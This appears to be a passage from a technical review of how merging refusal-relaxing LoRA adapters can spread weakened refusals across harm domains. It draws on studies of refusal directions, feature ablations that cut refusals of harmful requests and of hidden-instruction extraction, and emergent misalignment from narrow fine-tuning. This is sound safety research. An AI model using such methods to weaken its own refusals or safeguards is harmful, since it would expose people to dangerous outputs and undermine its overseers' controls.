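Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions consist of. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, and researchers label it by looking at the prompts that activate it most. The dictionary they used for Gemma has 16,384 features per layer.

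Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, including ones labelled as harmful content and disinformation. Others appeared only in a narrower category, such as targeted abuse or instructions for crimes. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a reusable core of features, with a tail of others specific to a domain or a style of refusing. Their causal test supports the shared core, since strengthening the ten top-ranked features for any one kind of refusal raised refusal in general, while strengthening random features had a much weaker effect.

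Their counts of shared features are weaker evidence. They compared the 1,000 top-ranked features for each kind of refusal, and at a middle layer 951 of those for hate speech also appeared in the list for crime. But only about 90 features are active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word) at that layer, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and these would inflate the overlap. The features' labels also vary with the dataset. One feature's label was about harmful public messages in the combined data, but about unsupported media formats in another benchmark.

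### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, divided the refusal process into two stages by reading activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests that the model went on to answer. After the fixed markers that follow the request, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

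That grouping is correlational, so Zhao and colleagues added a causal test. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". So the two directions do different things, although both can make a model refuse a harmless request. It is less clear that the refusal push left the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a word used to refuse, and a push towards refusal would favour it anyway.

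The finding most relevant to adapters, according to the paper's summary, is that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Suppose an adapter changes the first stage so that cybersecurity requests no longer register as harmful. Those requests then no longer trigger the second stage, but biosecurity requests still register through partly different signals, so the model still refuses them. If the adapter instead weakens the second stage, which every domain relies on, refusal falls in all of them.

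Ordinary fine-tuning seems to act mostly on the second stage. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signal of harmfulness was largely unchanged in models trained to accept harmful requests. They hypothesize that the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread to other domains because it alters surface representations of refusal that the domains share. *HARC* (2026) builds on the same distinction, presenting a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together so that an attack can't easily suppress one without the other.

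An adapter can act on the shared stage and still affect refusals in only one domain. Tan and colleagues' adapters are meant to produce a shift along a refusal direction that other domains also use, but this doesn't change biosecurity refusals as long as the adapter's matrix A outputs zeros for biosecurity prompts. The boundary then depends entirely on how well A separates the domains. Separating chemistry from hate speech should be easier than separating it from biosecurity.

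### How separable is the first stage?

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for the part of harm recognition specific to a single category, using 11 categories in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For each category, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and a plan for growing tomatoes, and computed a harm direction from the difference. They then subtracted the part it shared with a general harm direction computed from all categories. The remainder, which they call the category residual, is perpendicular to the general harm direction at that layer.

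Adding a residual to a harmless request could make the request look harmful, so not all recognition of harm runs through the general signal. The effect was strong in all three models for hate and violence and for adult content. It was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy, and weak or absent for the other five categories, including malware and fraud. The categories ranked nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

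Some domains have their own harm signal, which an adapter could in principle target. Malware appears to depend more on the general signal, so cybersecurity may be among the harder domains to relax in isolation. The adapter results don't clearly support this, since the cybersecurity adapters also relaxed refusals in some other domains but hardly at all in others.

The same experiments show that recognition of harm and refusal can change separately. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 61 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised harm judgements by 5 points and caused refusals on 7%.

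Park and colleagues also found that adding a residual usually increased the general harm signal in later layers, even though each residual starts out perpendicular to general harm. Wollschläger and colleagues had warned about this effect, and it was larger than with random perpendicular directions. Changing only one domain's signal can therefore change the shared signal in later layers. Park and colleagues added residuals only to harmless prompts, so it is still unknown whether weakening one would lower the general signal on harmful prompts.

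In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separately reduced Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests and its refusals to reveal its hidden instructions. Switching off middle-layer features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal instructions at 100%. Switching off the features linked to questions about instructions cut refusals to reveal them to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests were still at 95%.

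This is causal evidence of separate machinery, but for an easy case, since the directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of only 0.25, compared with 0.92 for hate speech and crime. The experiment also tested only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind. Many of the lost refusals became evasive replies rather than answers. On a second measure, which separated formal refusals from evasions, formal refusals to questions about instructions fell from 65% to 40% while evasions rose from 35% to 50%.

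Their comparison of layers suggests that spillover may arise late in the network. They scored compliance from 0 to 5. At the middle layer, the edit aimed at harmful content raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points and with questions about instructions by 0.05. Near the end of the network, the same kind of edit raised them by 0.75 and 0.65, though the 0.65 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.35. Still, the late spillover fits the two-stage account, since the most prominent features at the late layer concerned apologies and warnings, while those at an early layer concerned procedures and chemical reactions.

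### Shared subspaces in emergent misalignment

The refusal studies edited one model at a time. Research on emergent misalignment has compared models after separate fine-tuning runs, which is closer to the situation before a merge. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined three LoRA adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. All three shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 on Nadaf's index, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

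That similarity is correlational, but Nadaf also ran causal tests on a small subspace of directions taken from the model before fine-tuning. The subspace captures the difference between reading the same text as a reckless speaker's words and as a careful speaker's. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing the subspace also eliminated the bad advice in the training domain, so the test didn't separate learning to give that advice from becoming misaligned more broadly.

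Shared machinery is harder to establish in the weights. Blocking weight updates along the same subspace changed nothing. Nadaf then built a second subspace from the weight changes the adapters had in common. Preventing a new fine-tune from using this second subspace reduced a score for leaning towards misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.05 depending on how one groups the test prompts.

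Adapters can also look unrelated and still have similar effects. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model reduced misalignment in others trained on different data. A rank-1 adapter learned a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to that one, but the two had similar effects later in the network.

Two other papers suggest why models tend to learn the shared solution. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that because a model's features overlap, strengthening one also strengthens nearby harmful features in proportion to their similarity. Mushtaq and colleagues similarly found spillover where concepts overlapped. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model can learn bad behaviour that stays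 within its training domain, but the general version is more stable and more efficient. Learning the narrow version required an extra penalty during training. If refusal works similarly, the penalty in Tan and colleagues' method is essential, and an adapter trained without one would drift towards relaxing refusals in every domain.

How well a model has learned a task may also affect how much changes spread between domains. In their small artificial model, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more between domains on tasks the model had already mastered, possibly because mastered tasks use computations that all domains share. This finding is a correlation across six tasks. Most chat models refuse harmful requests very reliably, so if the pattern holds for them, changes to refusal in one domain would spread to others.

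The type of fine-tuning also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code produced broad misalignment with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. When harmless training data weakened refusals, however, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning.

Nadaf also tested one merge of four adapters trained on different domains. The merged model moved towards misaligned answers less than three of the four adapters did alone, even though such adapters push in similar directions and their effects might be expected to compound. Nadaf measured this movement by the log-probability of misaligned answers, which can rise without misalignment. An adapter trained on harmless data from four domains raised it by 115.2, almost as much as the merge did (115.6).

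## When do the effects of two adapters simply add?

When a provider merges two adapters, their weight changes add exactly, but their effects on refusal may not. The effects add in a single linear layer, which limits how much the merge can disturb prompts outside the target domains. In a whole network they add only approximately, and the approximation gets worse as the adapters get stronger. Even when the effects inside the model add exactly, the refusal rate can fall by much more than the sum of the drops each adapter causes alone.

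### One linear layer

Tan and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a single weight matrix W₀ that receives a fixed input h. Let ΔWᵢ be adapter i's correction to that matrix (the product of its two thin matrices). With N adapters merged, the layer's output is

W₀h + ΔW₁h + ΔW₂h + … + ΔW_N h

Each adapter contributes the same shift whether or not the others are present. Now suppose h comes from a prompt outside every target domain, and let εᵢ be the length of adapter i's shift, ‖ΔWᵢh‖. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

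‖merged output − base output‖ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N ≤ N × (the largest εᵢ)

If three adapters shift the output by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the merged layer shifts it by at most 0.6, and by that much only if all three shifts point the same way. This worst case is plausible for relaxation adapters, since they all push towards answering and may do so along much the same refusal direction.

A similar bound holds within a target domain. On a cybersecurity prompt, the merged layer's output differs from the output with only the cybersecurity adapter by at most the sum of the sizes of the other adapters' shifts. A hate-speech adapter that barely changes the layer's output on such prompts therefore can't cancel much of the cybersecurity adapter's effect in that layer.

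Tan and colleagues note that this does not show that effects add across a whole transformer block, which contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them. They also note that it does not guarantee small shifts on prompts unlike the training examples, or that the final refusals and answers will stay the same.

The training penalises changes in a block's output, but the bound requires small shifts at each matrix inside the block. An adapter could avoid the penalty with two large shifts inside the block that cancel before reaching its output, and adding a second adapter could stop them from cancelling.

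Even in one layer, the result depends on adding the full corrections. Averaging the thin matrices instead introduces the unwanted mixed products described earlier. It also cuts each adapter to a quarter of its strength rather than half, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows. On eight image-classification tasks, *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that merging the thin matrices separately typically lowered average performance by more than 10%.

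Rounding can also make the sum inexact. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared models that kept a LoRA adapter separate with the same models after folding the adapter into weights stored in a 16-bit format. Without rounding, the two versions would be identical. Only 3 of 51 pairs met the paper's standard, which included giving the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts, and the worst pair agreed on 92.4%. For one training method, rounding seems to have erased part of a small, spread-out update. A merged model might therefore behave differently from its adapters because of rounding rather than any interaction between them.

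### From one layer to a whole network

For a whole network, it helps to follow a single number. Take one biosecurity prompt and let m be its refusal margin, for instance the log-probability that the model begins with a refusal minus the log-probability that it begins with an answer. Let τ_A and τ_B be the task vectors of a cybersecurity adapter and a hate-speech adapter. Near the base model, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

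m(merged) ≈ m(base) + [g·τ_A + ½τ_AᵀHτ_A] + [g·τ_B + ½τ_BᵀHτ_B] + τ_AᵀHτ_B

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another.

The first bracket is the spillover that adapter A causes alone, and the second is adapter B's. They add. Only the last term, the cross term, needs both adapters, so it is the true interaction. The four models from the earlier comparison isolate it:

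m(merged) − m(A) − m(B) + m(base) ≈ τ_AᵀHτ_B

Running both adapters at half strength halves the main part of each spillover, g·τ, but cuts the cross term to a quarter, so the effects of weak adapters come closer to simply adding than those of strong ones. The number of adapters also matters because each pair has its own cross term. These terms may be positive or negative, so they can partly cancel.

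Researchers use similar expansions for ordinary merges. *MAP* (2024) treats a merged model's score on a task as a quadratic function of the merging coefficients. A quadratic fitted to the scores at, say, 20 pairs of coefficients can then predict the scores at other pairs. *DisTaC* (2025) expands the loss for two merged task vectors and finds that one task's vector can raise or lower the other task's loss.

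The expansion is reliable only for small changes. Tan and colleagues' cybersecurity adapter reduced refusal in its own domain from 98% to 3%, which may be too large a change for the expansion to hold. On prompts far from that domain, the adapter's effect may be small enough, and those prompts matter most for spillover.

### Where the interaction comes from

Stacking layers is enough to create an interaction, even if every layer is linear. Suppose adapter A changes the first of two layers by ΔA and adapter B changes the second by ΔB. For an input x, the output is

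(W₂ + ΔB)(W₁ + ΔA)x = W₂W₁x + W₂ΔAx + ΔBW₁x + ΔBΔAx

In the last term, adapter B's correction acts on the shift from adapter A. B's training never included that shift, so B was not trained to ignore it. The one-layer bound avoids this problem by holding the input h fixed. Tan and colleagues search for a refusal direction separately for each target, so two of their adapters can be in different blocks. The later adapter then receives activations that the earlier one has changed.

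*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) argues that such errors build up from early layers to later ones, and that the problem is worse for LoRA. Each LoRA update is confined to a few directions, so updates for different tasks are more likely to conflict along the same ones.

Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others, multiplies two quantities that adapters can change. It scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of a query q from one and a key k from the other. If adapter A changes the query by Δq and adapter B changes the key by Δk, the new score is

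(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

Again, the last term exists only when both adapters are present. For refusals, this term might make the model pay less attention to the word that marks a request as dangerous than it would with either adapter alone.

Activation functions introduce thresholds. The simplest, ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit receives −1 on some prompt and each adapter raises this by 0.6. Either adapter alone brings the input to −0.4, so the unit still outputs zero, but both together bring it to 0.2, which the unit passes on. Current language models mostly use smoother functions, which make the transition gradual, but the effects still don't add.

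### Weight disentanglement

Adding is a weaker property than staying separate. A provider who merges two adapters would ideally want no spillover at all, and Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define a property that amounts to this. A model has weight disentanglement for a set of tasks if each task vector changes the model's output only on that task's own inputs:

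- on an input from task t, the merged model gives the same output as the base model with task vector t alone
- on an input from none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the base model.

For relaxation adapters, this would mean that biosecurity refusals stay exactly as they were. The definition assumes that the tasks' inputs don't overlap, but refusal domains can. A request to hack a chemical plant's control system belongs to two domains, so the definition gives no single correct output for it.

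Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this ideal with a disentanglement error. For two tasks, it adds up how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of the relevant single-task model. They computed it on pairs of image-classification tasks for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The error was small close to the original weights and grew once both merging coefficients exceeded 1. It uses only inputs from the two merged tasks, so it would not show that a cybersecurity adapter and a hate-speech adapter together weakened refusals in biosecurity.

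Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the smallest CLIP network from random weights on each task separately, accuracy averaged 48.5%. Merging the resulting task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as no training. They also found that larger pretrained models were more disentangled, which is mildly encouraging for models bigger than those in the refusal experiments, although the finding concerns image recognition.

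### Linearised models add perfectly and still leak

The simplest way to make effects add is to remove the curvature. A linearised model replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the base weights, much as a tangent line replaces a curve near one point:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights for the input x. Adding two task vectors now adds J(x)τ_A and J(x)τ_B to the outputs, with no cross terms.

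Ordinary fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights too far for the model to behave as if it were linear in them. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put ordinary task vectors for eight tasks into the linearised version of the smallest network, merged accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so merging had also relied on the nonlinear parts. This fits the definition of disentanglement, which requires each effect to stay on its own inputs but not to be linear in the weights.

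Language-model adapters can behave more linearly if training keeps them small. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a small language model, with a penalty on moving away from the starting weights. On a test of grammatical judgement, a moderate penalty cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35. The gap between the model's predictions and those of its linearised version (measured by KL divergence) shrank from 0.21 to 0.14, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. The strongest penalty narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy by five points.

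Linearity doesn't prevent spillover, however. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, work out how far adding task vector B at strength λ moves a linearised model's outputs on task A's inputs. The squared distance is

λ²‖J(x)τ_B‖²

If J(x)τ_B isn't zero on biosecurity prompts, adapter B leaks there, and merging adds its leak to those of the other adapters without any interaction. Porrello and colleagues therefore penalise J(x)τ_B during training. They summarise the other tasks' data in matrices computed in advance, so someone training one adapter doesn't need that data.

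Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, reach the same condition. They prove that, under the linear approximation, two tasks are disentangled exactly when each task vector has no first-order effect on the model's outputs for the other task's inputs. Their method encourages this with a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update to be perpendicular to one another. It raised the merged accuracy of the largest CLIP network on eight tasks from 84.1% to 88.2%.

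In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters more that fine-tuning is linear or that it affects only its own task's inputs. They trained an ordinary network to imitate the activations of a linearised one and penalised changes likely to affect other inputs, using a large general dataset to estimate which changes those were. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after merging eight image tasks, either as a plain sum or with the best common coefficient.

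| Training method | Plain sum | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0 | 73.5 |
| Linearised model | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Linearised, with Porrello and colleagues' penalty | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Sommariva and colleagues' full method | 88.3 | 88.3 |

The original model scored 48.4% without fine-tuning, and eight separately fine-tuned models averaged 92.8%. The plain sum of ordinary task vectors scored lower than the original model. Linearising recovered most of the loss, but a linearised model with no penalty still scored well below the separate models.

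Sommariva and colleagues' method combines imitating a linear model, which mostly made the effects add, with a penalty against affecting other inputs, which mostly kept the effects local. Each part helped when used alone, but the penalty came closer to matching the full method. This supports Tan and colleagues' emphasis on off-domain neutrality, because an adapter that does nothing on biosecurity prompts can't leak there or interact with another adapter's leak.

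The evidence comes mainly from classification, where a merge succeeds if the right label still gets the highest score. Sommariva and colleagues ran one test on a chat model, combining preferences for helpfulness and brevity in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They used only the imitation part of the method and call the study preliminary.

### When margins add but refusal rates don't

In terms of refusal rates, the excess spillover defined earlier is

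excess = R(A) + R(B) − R(base) − R(merged)

A positive value means the merged model lost more refusals than the sum of the separate losses. One can compute the same quantity using margins instead of rates, and the two results may differ.

Suppose the probability of refusing a prompt is a logistic function of its margin, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This S-shaped curve is nearly flat when refusal is almost certain and steepest when refusing and answering are equally likely. Take a prompt with a margin of 4 and two adapters that each subtract 1.5:

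| | Base | A alone | B alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Refusal probability | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.731 |

The margins add exactly, so there is no interaction. But each adapter alone lowers the probability by 0.058, for a sum of 0.116, while the merge lowers it by 0.251. More than half of that fall therefore counts as excess spillover on the probability scale. This happens because the first adapter moves the prompt through the flat part of the curve, and the second then moves it down the steep part.

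The sign can also flip. If the base margin is 1 instead of 4, the same two adapters each lower the probability by 0.354, or 0.707 in total, but merging them lowers it by only 0.612. The merge now seems safer than expected, again without any interaction.

A result that looks additive can also hide an interaction. In the first example, a merged refusal probability of 0.866 would exactly match what adding the separate falls in probability predicts. But the merged margin would be 1.87 instead of 1, which means the adapters had partly cancelled each other's effects.

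If the model always picks the likelier of refusing and answering, the curve becomes a step at zero, and the model refuses whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose 40% of the biosecurity prompts have a margin of 2, each adapter subtracts 1.5 from it, and the other prompts stay on the same side of zero. Neither adapter alone changes any refusals, but together they lower the margin to −1, so the merged model answers all of that 40%. The worst case described earlier, with refusal rates of 95% for the base and each adapter but 55% for the merge, can therefore occur even when the adapters' effects on the margin add exactly.

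The provider loses those refusals whatever the cause. But if margins add, the provider can predict the collapse by measuring the margin with each adapter alone. The single adapters' refusal rates would not have revealed it. Most of the chat models in the refusal experiments start with refusal rates close to 100%, where the rate gives little idea of how much margin is left.

### Did merging bring back suppressed reasoning?

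*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) claims that adapters can interact when merged, bringing back behaviour that training had suppressed. That behaviour was showing written reasoning, such as special tags around a chain of thought or phrases like "Step 1:", rather than answering harmful requests. Refusal is similar in that later training holds back something the model can still do, and a merge might release it.

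Zou trained two rank-16 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B, one on medical text for domain knowledge and the other on medical instructions so that the model would follow directions. The merged weights were

W = W₀ + α·ΔW_text + (1 − α)·ΔW_instructions

with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. As the text adapter's share grew, the model again wrote reasoning markers, even when the prompt forbade them. Zou saw the same trend with a second set of adapters and concluded that merging had caused a structural conflict inside the model.

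The design can't establish that. Raising α strengthens the text adapter and weakens the instruction adapter at the same time, so the markers might return only because the instruction adapter suppresses them less. Separating these explanations would require testing each adapter alone at the strength it has in the merge. The text adapter's updates were also consistently larger, so even an equal mix was weighted towards it.

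The headline figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase in reasoning markers, compares the text adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0), so it doesn't measure the effect of mixing them. Zou attributes the figure to eight model families, but the cross-model results behind it come from models without fine-tuning. In those results, an unmodified Qwen3-8B wrote markers in 64% to 72% of its responses under the strictest prompt.

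Zou also reports that performance got worse non-monotonically as α rose, which is better evidence of something beyond simple addition. If the effects on a margin were purely first-order, the margin would change linearly with α and could not reverse direction. A reversal could still come from the curvature of one adapter's own effect, or from chance, since the sweep used a single random seed. Another problem, which Zou acknowledges, is that the medical dataset may contain reasoning traces, so one of the adapters could have learned to write them.

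Zou also removed one direction from the model's output scores. In a reasoning model, this cut the share of responses that broke the required format from over 80% to under 35%. This is causal evidence about what produces the markers, but it doesn't show that merging two adapters activates them.

*Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) merged an adapter trained on Portuguese oil-well drilling reports with one trained to answer questions about them. Unlike Zou's study, it also tested each adapter alone at the strength it had in the merge. On Llama 3.1 8B, merging in a small share of the drilling adapter slightly improved on the question-answering adapter's best result. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the merged model did worse than either adapter alone whenever the drilling adapter had at least half the weight. If both adapters help on their own at those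 strengths, simple addition can't easily explain why the two together do worse than either.

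## Does making adapters orthogonal keep their effects apart?

Making two adapters orthogonal does not by itself keep their effects separate. Even when the inner product of their weight updates is exactly zero, both updates can push the model towards answering a biosecurity prompt. Biosecurity refusals are safe if neither adapter responds much to the activations of biosecurity prompts. Orthogonality is still attractive because researchers can compute it from the weights alone, and encouraging it improves many merges. The evidence comes from classification, image generation and ordinary refusal training rather than from merged relaxation adapters.

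### Weights, outputs and behaviour

To find the inner product of two weight updates, one multiplies each entry of ΔW₁ by the matching entry of ΔW₂ and adds up the results. Weight orthogonality means that the total is zero. For two LoRA adapters, the total equals

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The product B₁ᵀB₂ compares the directions in which the adapters push, and A₂A₁ᵀ compares the input directions they respond to. If either product is zero, so is the whole expression. Two adapters can therefore push in exactly the same direction and still have orthogonal weights, as long as they respond to perpendicular input directions.

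Orthogonal outputs are a different property, which holds for an input h when the shifts ΔW₁h and ΔW₂h are perpendicular. This depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so the shifts may be perpendicular for a cybersecurity prompt but not for a biosecurity one.

The provider wants each adapter to change refusals only in its own domain, a property called weight disentanglement. Orthogonality in one layer can't guarantee this, because later layers may combine perpendicular shifts. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed representational independence as a stricter test for refusal directions.

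### Two orthogonal updates that add up

The simplest adapters have rank 1. Let u, v₁ and v₂ be directions of length one, with v₁ perpendicular to v₂, and let u lie along the refusal direction, pointing towards an answer. Adapter 1 relaxes cybersecurity and adapter 2 relaxes hate speech:

ΔW₁ = uv₁ᵀ and ΔW₂ = uv₂ᵀ

Each adapter adds a multiple of u to the output, scaled by how much of its own input direction is present in h. The inner product of the two weight updates is (u·u)(v₁·v₂) = 1 × 0 = 0, so they are orthogonal.

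Now take a biosecurity prompt whose activations have a component of 0.3 along v₁ and another of 0.3 along v₂. The merged layer adds

ΔW₁h + ΔW₂h = 0.3u + 0.3u = 0.6u

If the model answers only when the push exceeds 0.5, it refuses this prompt with either adapter alone and answers it with both. The two adapters' effects in this layer add exactly, and making their weights orthogonal doesn't reduce them.

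Conversely, two identical updates uvᵀ are as far from orthogonal as possible, but they have no effect on biosecurity if biosecurity activations have no component along v. Weight orthogonality is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the boundary to hold. Whether it holds depends on how much the off-domain activations overlap with the adapters' input directions. If the component along each direction falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the merged push falls from 0.6 to 0.06.

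Perpendicular output directions would help a little, because the combined shift would have a length of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, instead of 0.6. But several perpendicular directions can each control refusal, so both parts of the shift may still move the model towards an answer.

### Orthogonality that takes the data into account

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives a general version of this point for a linear output on fixed features. If a model already does a task perfectly, changing its weights by Δ raises its squared error on that task by

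½ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the task's inputs and records which directions those inputs use. When two updates act together, their interaction is Δ₁ᵀΣΔ₂. This matches the ordinary inner product (up to a constant) only if the inputs spread equally in all directions, which the activations of real prompts generally don't. In the example above, each push of 0.3 costs ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, but the joint push of 0.6 costs 0.18, twice the sum of the separate costs.

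Störk tested the idea by merging models trained on images of digits at five rotations. Merging according to Σ left a residual error of 0.032, compared with 0.38 for a merge based on ordinary distances between weights. The test used fixed random features, as the theory assumes, so it is weak evidence about a whole language model.

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, apply the same principle to LoRA. On an input h₁ from task 1, the adapter for task 2 adds an unwanted shift B₂A₂h₁. Before training that adapter, they collect activations from task 1 in a matrix H₁, one row per sample, and choose the A₂ that solves

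minimise ‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖² subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I

The condition rules out the useless solution A₂ = 0. The best A₂ consists of the directions that task 1's activations use least. Even this A₂ did not bring the expression to zero, because the activations of real samples had some component in every available direction. The method, called OSRM (Orthogonal Subspaces for Robust model Merging), leaves B₂ unconstrained so that the adapter can still learn its own task.

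Keeping A₂ fixed during training hurt the adapter's performance on its own task. Zhang and Zhou therefore use the solution only as a starting point, and training then changes it by up to about 14%.

When adapters for eight language-understanding tasks were merged by a plain weighted sum, OSRM raised the average score from 70.0 to 76.6 for RoBERTa-large, a small language model, and from 63.3 to 72.8 for Llama 3 8B. Llama's scores rose on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on three, and a single test of grammatical judgement accounts for more than half of its average gain. With TIES merging on Llama, OSRM lowered the average slightly, from 53.0 to 52.7.

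A provider using OSRM for refusals would have to include prompts from every domain where the model should keep refusing, whereas Zhang and Zhou included only the tasks they were merging. They also replace each task's activations with their average to save memory. An adapter that has no effect on the average biosecurity prompt may still affect an unusual one. Tan and colleagues' penalty on off-domain shifts, by contrast, applies throughout training.

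Related domains are harder to separate. When Zhang and Zhou used 5,000 samples per task instead of 100, the average score under one merging method fell from 83.3 to 78.6, below the 81.2 it had reached without OSRM. They suspect that the constraint began to discard knowledge the tasks share, and chemistry and biosecurity probably share a good deal of knowledge too.

*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for merging methods that separate tasks by projecting their updates onto chosen directions. It measures the overlap γ between two capabilities with an inner product that accounts for behaviour. If each capability has length one and the projection preserves both to within a relative error ε, the remaining overlap is at least γ − 2ε − ε². To remove an overlap of 0.2 completely, the projection has to distort at least one capability by nearly 10%. The theorem applies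 to updates that already exist, so better training might still produce adapters that overlap less.

### Where orthogonal weights do help

*Decouple and Orthogonalize* tests orthogonality on finished adapters. Its method, DO-Merging, changes them slightly to lower their inner products, without using any data. It also splits each update into the sizes and directions of its columns and merges these separately, so a large update doesn't dominate the direction of the merge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after merging adapters for eight image-classification tasks in three vision networks.

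| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 74.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 |
| Orthogonalised only | 76.9 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| Size and direction separated only | 74.9 | 77.1 | 83.2 |
| Both | 77.9 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

Orthogonalising alone raised accuracy by two to three points. Accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers reversed the procedure to make the adapters less orthogonal. Because they deliberately changed orthogonality in both directions, this is better evidence than a correlation between orthogonality and accuracy would be.

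The result is compatible with the counterexample. DO-Merging orthogonalises the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which makes the adapters' input directions more distinct. Each training step changes A only along the activations of the adapter's own prompts, so a cybersecurity adapter's input directions come partly from cybersecurity prompts. A hate-speech adapter with perpendicular input directions should therefore respond less to cybersecurity prompts.

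This protects the two target domains from each other, but it does little for biosecurity if neither adapter's training included biosecurity prompts. The image experiments, like the disentanglement error, covered only the merged tasks, so they couldn't have detected damage to other tasks.

Liu and colleagues' orthogonality penalty also improved merges. They treat orthogonality as a geometric consequence of tasks relying on different features. Refusals in different domains share many features, so making their adapters orthogonal would not necessarily make them rely on different ones.

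In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use "orthogonal" to describe a relation between an adapter and the base model. They trained LoRA adapters to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of one set of jailbreak attacks fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Retraining all the weights on the same data also stopped the attacks, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3%.

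They attribute the difference to orthogonality between the update's main input directions and those of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full retraining. But a value below 0.1 is unremarkable, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest among thousands of random pairs would be around 0.06. Adapters for finance and coding had higher similarities and damaged general ability more, but this comparison covers only three adapters.

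The paper's activation measurements are more useful evidence. LoRA refusal training changed the weights more than full retraining did in most layers, but it shifted the model's activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts. A relaxation adapter needs this kind of selective response, and Mou and colleagues measured it directly on prompts instead of inferring it from weights.

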